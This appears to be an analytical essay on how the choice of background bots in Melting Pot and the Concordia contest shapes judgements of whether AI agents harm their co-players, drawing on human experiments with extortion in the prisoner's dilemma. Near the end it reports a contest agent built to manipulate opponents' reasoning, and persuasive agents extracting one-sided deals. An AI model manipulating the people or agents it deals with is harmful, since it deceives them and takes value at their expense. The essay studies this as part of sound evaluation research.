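Some bots have a fixed way of doing things and don't exploit or punish anyone. Newcomers help these bots if they do things the same way and hurt them if they don't.

In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry ripens faster the more berries of its colour there are on the map. If there are $b$ berries of its colour, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$ per step. With 348 berry plants on the map, a berry takes about 575 steps to ripen on average if all the plants have the same colour, and about 1,724 steps, most of a 2,000-step episode, if the three colours are equally common.

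While all the berries are unripe, the expected number that ripen per step is $5\times10^{-6}$ times the sum of the squared colour counts. With two colours in proportions $s$ and $1-s$, the crop therefore ripens at a fraction

$$s^2+(1-s)^2$$

of the rate for a single colour.

One scenario puts four focal players who prefer red among twelve bots that plant green. If the focal players accept green, the whole map can turn green and the fraction is 1. If they keep a quarter of the map red, it falls to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the crop ripens more than a third more slowly. Leibo and colleagues warn that focal players who insist on their own colour here can only make everyone worse off. In another scenario with the same numbers of players, the bots plant red, so the same insistence on red speeds up the growth of the bots' crop. An evaluator who ran only one of these scenarios would therefore judge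 the same behaviour harmful or helpful depending on which one it was.

How hard the visitors work in this game doesn't indicate how much harm they do. Four visitors that work hard at planting red undo part of the green-planting bots' planting, which the bots could finish if the visitors planted nothing.

Focal players can also punish bots for breaking a convention. When fourteen focal players are joined by two bots that plant the wrong colour, Agapiou and colleagues advise the focal players to sanction the bots. A second hit takes 10 points from a bot, as much as it gets for five berries of its favourite colour. Following this advice directly lowers the bots' returns, at least at first, even if they later benefit from a more uniform crop.

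The 2021 focal scores give a rough estimate of how much a convention affects bots' earnings. In Pure Coordination, the bots together earn as much from meeting a lone visitor as the visitor does. The selfish A3C visitor earned 2.7 points among bots that favour the first of three colours, 1.1 among those that favour the second and 1.6 among those that favour the third. The first group of bots therefore earned more than twice as much from meeting this visitor as the second group did, although the colours are interchangeable under the rules.

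Bach or Stravinsky gives a similar result. Two players who make matching choices get 3 and 2 points, and the choice decides which of them gets the 3. The bots therefore earn between two thirds and one and a half times as much from a visitor as the visitor earns from them. Selfish A3C visitors earned 8.3 points among bots that always choose Bach and 1.7 among bots that always choose Stravinsky. The Bach bots must have earned at least 5.5 points from meeting the visitor, and the Stravinsky bots at most about 2.6. The visitors came from a single training run, and another run might have settled on the opposite convention. The estimates leave out any indirect effects, such as bots having less time to meet each other.

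### Which comparisons survive a change of bots?

A sound comparison still requires two focal populations to play the same scenario with the same bots. Using other bots can change both the size of the difference between the populations and which one ranks higher.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are enough to reverse the order. Suppose one focal agent meets a bot once and defects, before that bot has its ten meetings with a second bot. Another focal agent meets the bot five times, after those ten meetings, and defects every time. The table shows how much lower the two bots' total payoff is than if the focal agent had cooperated in the same meetings.

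| Focal agent | Both bots always cooperate | Both bots retaliate after one defection |
|---|---|---|
| Defects once, early | 3 | 40 |
| Defects five times, late | 15 | 11 |

The second agent does five times as much damage as the first when the bots cooperate unconditionally, but the first does almost four times as much as the second when the bots retaliate. (The 11 comes from one meeting in which the bot gets 0 instead of 3 and four in which it gets 1 instead of 3.) The two columns measure harm to different kinds of bots, and neither is more correct than the other, so a claim that one agent is more harmful needs to name the bots.

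How often this happens in practice is harder to establish, because Leibo and colleagues published scenario-by-scenario numbers only for focal scores. The ranking of agents by focal score can be quite stable. In three of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, one visitor joins seven bots, which either always cooperate or retaliate after one or two defections. The six kinds of trained agent finish in the same order in all three, apart from one tie.

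The number of bots mattered more in that game. In the resident scenario, where six focal players played with two bots that always cooperated, all three prosocial groups outscored all three selfish ones. When one focal player played with seven such bots, every selfish group outscored the prosocial ones. Focal players in the resident scenario mostly met each other, so their scores depended more on how well they cooperated among themselves.

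In other games, the ranking by focal score changed with the type of bot, although the number of bots stayed the same. In Clean Up, the prosocial A3C agents had the highest focal score of the six populations when they visited the altruistic cleaners, but the third highest with each kind of turn-taking bot. In Bach or Stravinsky, selfish V-MPO agents scored far below the other selfish populations among the Bach bots and above them among the Stravinsky bots. Focal scores are only a guide to how the measured harm would change, because a population's effect on the bots may be more or less sensitive to the bots' design than its own return is.

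Averaging over scenarios makes the result depend on the mix of bots that the designers chose. Two of the four public contest scenarios for Territory: Rooms use bots that do nothing and score zero. If one population leaves the active bots with 100 points in each of the other two scenarios and another leaves them with 60, their background averages over all four are 50 and 30. Including the inactive bots halves the difference from 40 points to 20 without adding any information about either population.

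According to the contest appendix, the 51 final scenarios varied the numbers of focal players and bots, and whether the bots reciprocated, followed a convention or were a mixture of both. The contest charts combine all of a game's scenarios into one mean background return per team. A team could have a low mean because it exploited cooperative bots or because it provoked retaliating ones. Readers could distinguish between these cases if the results were reported separately for each scenario, with a description of the bots.

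The same caution applies to results from different releases. In the 2021 release, scenario 0 of Territory: Open had a bot that claimed a lot of land but rarely fired its beam, while in the 2022 release it had a bot that frequently attacked other players.

To test whether a finding depends on one feature of the bots, an evaluator can change that feature alone. Some Collaborative Cooking scenarios come close to this because they use the same bots at an earlier and a later point in training. A similar test for retaliation would keep a puppet bot's learned behaviours and change only the number of defections that triggers retaliation in its script. If a focal population lowered the background score at every threshold, the finding of harm would not depend on how quickly the bots retaliate.

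## Do effects on fixed bots predict effects on people and on agents that learn?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent's effect on Melting Pot's bots predicts its effect on people. Leibo and colleagues suggested it might, but no published study appears to have put people in the bots' places in a Melting Pot scenario and reported what they earned. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma give indirect evidence. In one, people lost more to an exploitative program than some simple bots would have, because the people reacted to it.

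### What would support the 2021 claim

A direct test would measure the background scores of several focal populations, then run the same scenarios with people in place of the bots. For a developer choosing between candidates, the two sets of returns only need to rank the populations in the same order. Suppose the bots earn 20, 15 and 5 apples each with three populations, and people earn 30, 26 and 12. The rankings match, even though the returns differ. If people instead earned 30, 12 and 26, a developer who relied on the bot scores would wrongly prefer the second population to the third.

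The test would need many groups of people, because players in one episode affect each other's returns. Four people in one game of Clean Up therefore count as closer to one observation than four. The evaluator would also have to repeat the comparison with different kinds of bots, because results with retaliating bots might predict people's losses in a game where results with unconditional cooperators do not.

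Leibo and colleagues were thinking of impacts on humans "in the real world". If an agent affected bots and people similarly in Clean Up, that would support using bots as stand-ins for people in that game, but it would not show that harmful behavior in the game, such as taking too many apples, predicts harmful behavior outside it, such as bad driving.

### What changes when the co-player can adapt

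A person who does badly alongside an agent can change strategy, retaliate or leave. Melting Pot's bots can react within an episode but don't learn, and the focal agents don't learn during a test either.

Let $U(\pi,x)$ be the average return of a co-player that uses policy $\pi$ alongside population $x$. Suppose it uses $\pi_0$ with the baseline population $b$, and changes to $\pi_1$ after some experience with the tested population $f$. The total effect on its return is

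$$U(\pi_1,f)-U(\pi_0,b)=\big[U(\pi_0,f)-U(\pi_0,b)\big]+\big[U(\pi_1,f)-U(\pi_0,f)\big].$$

A test with a bot that always follows $\pi_0$ measures only the first bracket and leaves out the second, which is the effect of adapting. If a single co-player adapts successfully in its own interest, the second bracket can't be negative, so the fixed bot overstates the lasting loss. For example, with the 2022 prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a bot that always cooperates gets 3 points per meeting with a cooperator and 0 with a defector. A learner that switches to defection against the defector gets 1, so its lasting loss is 2 points per meeting instead of 3.

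Leaving the defector can reduce the loss much further. If the learner leaves after two meetings and immediately finds a cooperative partner, it loses 6 points in total, however long the game lasts. This only works if the learner has somewhere else to go, and a player in Clean Up has no other orchard to collect apples from.

The second bracket can also be negative. People sometimes retaliate at their own expense, and several learners who each adapt sensibly can end up worse off together. A defector can cause learners to defect against each other, as it does with retaliating bots, but the learners may keep defecting in later episodes after the defector has gone. Melting Pot's bots start every episode with the same policies, so the background score doesn't measure any damage that lasts beyond the episode.

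### A strategy that profits from the co-player's learning

Adaptation can also make exploitation more profitable. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force an unfair division of the gains, which they call extortion. A player who adapts only to raise its own payoff does best against an extortioner by cooperating.

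One such strategy, which experimenters later tested on people, defects in the first round and whenever the other player defected in the previous round. If both players cooperated in the previous round, it cooperates with probability 0.692. If it defected and the other player cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.538.

With the same payoffs as in Melting Pot's 2022 version of the game, this rule ties the two players' long-run averages together. If $E$ is the extortioner's average and $C$ the co-player's,

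$$C-1=\tfrac{1}{3}(E-1).$$

The extortioner's gain over the mutual defection payoff is always three times its co-player's. If the co-player always defects, both get 1. If the co-player always cooperates, let $x$ be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. In the long run $x=0.692x+0.538(1-x)$, so $x$ is about 0.64. The co-player then averages $3x$, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 5 points whenever it defects on a cooperator, so it averages $3x+5(1-x)$, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get under mutual cooperation.

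If a selfish learner starts by always defecting against the extortioner and then learns that cooperating earns more, its average score would rise from 1 to 1.91 points per round. An evaluator who tracked only the learner's return would see an improvement. But the extortioner's lead would grow from 0 to 1.82 points per round, and the learner would still earn 1.09 less than it could with a partner who always cooperated in return.

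### People who refused to give in

People in one experiment mostly did not give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four fixed programs. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, with a strong and a mild version of each. The strongly generous program starts by cooperating, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after a defection. It never ends up ahead in the long run, and both sides earn most if the other player always cooperates. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

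The students could earn more by cooperating with any of the four programs, but they cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with the extortioners, compared with 67.7% with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which may be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all.

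Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less earned about 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned about 2.9 cents less. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as a form of punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning may also have reduced cooperation, but it doesn't easily explain why the equally complex generous programs got so much more of it.

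The extortionate programs earned more than their human co-players but less than the generous programs did. Generosity increased a program's payoff by over 18%.

### Would bots have predicted the students' losses?

The programs' rules are public, so we can calculate what various bots would have earned against them. The table shows these earnings against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs, in points per round over a long game. For the students' row, we subtracted the €10 show-up fee from their average earnings and converted the rest to points at 10 cents a point, a rate that fits the reported payoffs.

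| Co-player | Earns with extortioner | Earns with generous program | Difference | Program earns (extortionate / generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that always defects | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| Bot that always cooperates | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Bot that cooperates first, then copies the program's last move | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 |
| Students | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 / 2.4 |

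With any of the three bots, a developer would have seen that the extortioner is worse for its co-players, which is mildly encouraging for the 2021 claim. But the size of the loss is wrong in each case. A bot that cooperates at any constant rate, whatever its partner does, loses between 1.1 and 1.2 points per round, compared with 1.5 for the students. Its loss is too small because it doesn't cooperate less with the extortioner, as the students did. The copying bot reduces its cooperation more than the students did, so its loss is too large.

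The extortioner wins easily when its co-player always cooperates. When its co-players were students, it earned less than the generous program, and the students earned less too. A developer who chose agents by focal score and tested them only with unconditional cooperators would therefore choose the program that did worse with people.

A fixed bot can come much closer if it reacts as people do. Hilbe and colleagues report that their participants cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A bot that follows these two frequencies would average about 1.4 points with the extortioner and 2.8 with the generous program, a difference of 1.4. Some agreement is expected because the frequencies come from the same experiment, and the bot wouldn't reproduce the students' growing cooperation with the generous programs. Still, the result suggests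 that much of the error comes from how the bots react, and that designers could reduce it with data on human play.

Melting Pot's games would need more data than the experiment did, because each person in the experiment had one partner, two choices and a clear result after every round. A player in Clean Up may not see who is cleaning the river, and would have to work out that someone is free riding before reacting to it.

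### When people do give in

Extortion worked better when people knew they faced a program and had much longer to learn about it. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students, using the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous rules. They ran games of 60 or 500 rounds and told only some participants that their opponent was a program.

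When the students played 500 rounds knowing that they faced a program, the extortioners averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous programs 2.26. The students cooperated about equally often with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Extortion did not earn significantly more than generosity in any of the other three conditions. Among participants who played 500 rounds without knowing this, cooperation with the extortioners declined over time.

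Those averages imply, by the formula above and its counterpart for the generous program, that the students earned about 1.65 points per round with the extortioners and 2.75 with the generous programs. The difference, about 1.1, is smaller than the 1.5 in the earlier experiment and close to what a bot that always cooperates loses. The students lost less because they had stopped resisting, which also gave the extortioner a larger share of the joint payoff, so the smaller difference is not good evidence that the extortioner had become less harmful.

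Wang and colleagues suggest that people may demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. If so, data on how people treat each other could be a poor guide to how they treat an AI agent, and an evaluator would have to decide whether to tell the human players that their co-player is an AI. Wang and colleagues also point out that the students could not have escaped extortion without an option to leave the game.

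Allowing partner changes doesn't always protect the weaker side. In one treatment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, people played one another and partners could be replaced. Players matched with an extortionate person averaged 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those matched with someone else, and the extortioners gained by it.

Retaliation doesn't necessarily make an exploiter more cooperative either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people often defected against human extortioners, although full cooperation would have earned them more. The extortioners did not become more cooperative, and they earned less than generous players, excluding a €10 bonus for competitiveness. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*,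 found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion caused cooperation to break down. The same exploitative behaviour can therefore produce a lasting transfer from one player to the other, or losses for both.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

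The 2024 contest that followed the 2023 Melting Pot event replaced the bots with co-players that could talk. It ran on Concordia, a framework in which language models play characters in a text-based world and a game master, also run by a language model, decides the outcomes of their actions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In the five substrates, characters haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, decide whether to strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, or play games such as the prisoner's dilemma on a reality show.

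The organisers designed the background players around familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only if others do. These players could respond to arguments, which Melting Pot's bots can't, but the contest included no human players. All entrants wrote code around the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even then and sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The results are therefore weak evidence of how more capable agents would treat their co-players.

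As in Melting Pot, there were resident and visitor scenarios. A language model assigned scores according to the outcome of each episode. Smith and colleagues rescaled these using the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario so, unlike in Melting Pot's normalised scores, the meaning of 0 and 1 doesn't depend on who else entered. The average score was 0.426. The ranking itself used Elo ratings, which depend on how often one entry beats another.

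Of the 25 teams that submitted final agents, the top five advanced to a second round, where their agents played with each other and a baseline agent. The ranking changed with the co-players. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had the highest Elo rating in the first round. In the second, it had the lowest of the six, below the baseline agent, although it placed fourth under three other ranking methods. The overall winner, taehun_cgcal, had been fourth on Elo in the first round. Elo ratings can be unstable when entries are close, as these were, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that results with prepared co-players carry over to other co-players. The rankings are based on the agents' own scores, so they give no direct evidence about harm to co-players.

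Smith and colleagues published no background returns. They write that the game master computed scores for the co-players as well as the focal agents, so the organisers could presumably have reported them. They relied on focal scores because they had designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains.

A trade can benefit both sides even when one side gets nearly all of the gain. Suppose a merchant paid 2 coins for a crate of fruit that a buyer can resell for 5. At a price of 3, the merchant gains 1 coin and the buyer gains 2. At 4.50, the merchant gains 2.50 and the buyer gains 0.50. Both deals create 3 coins of value, but a focal merchant scores higher with the second, and the extra 1.50 coins come entirely from the buyer's share.

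Some entrants looked for advantages of this kind. One agent, peace_agent, manipulates opponents' reasoning, its creators say, by repeating their stated actions in altered form. Another agent, Sherlock, tried to identify copies of itself and changed its strategy when it found none. The winning Melting Pot entry had similarly treated fellow members and bots differently.

Smith and colleagues found that persuasion separated the top entries from the baseline agent more clearly than any other ability. A persuasive agent may talk its co-players into a deal that helps everyone or one that mostly helps itself, and the co-players' returns would help distinguish the two.
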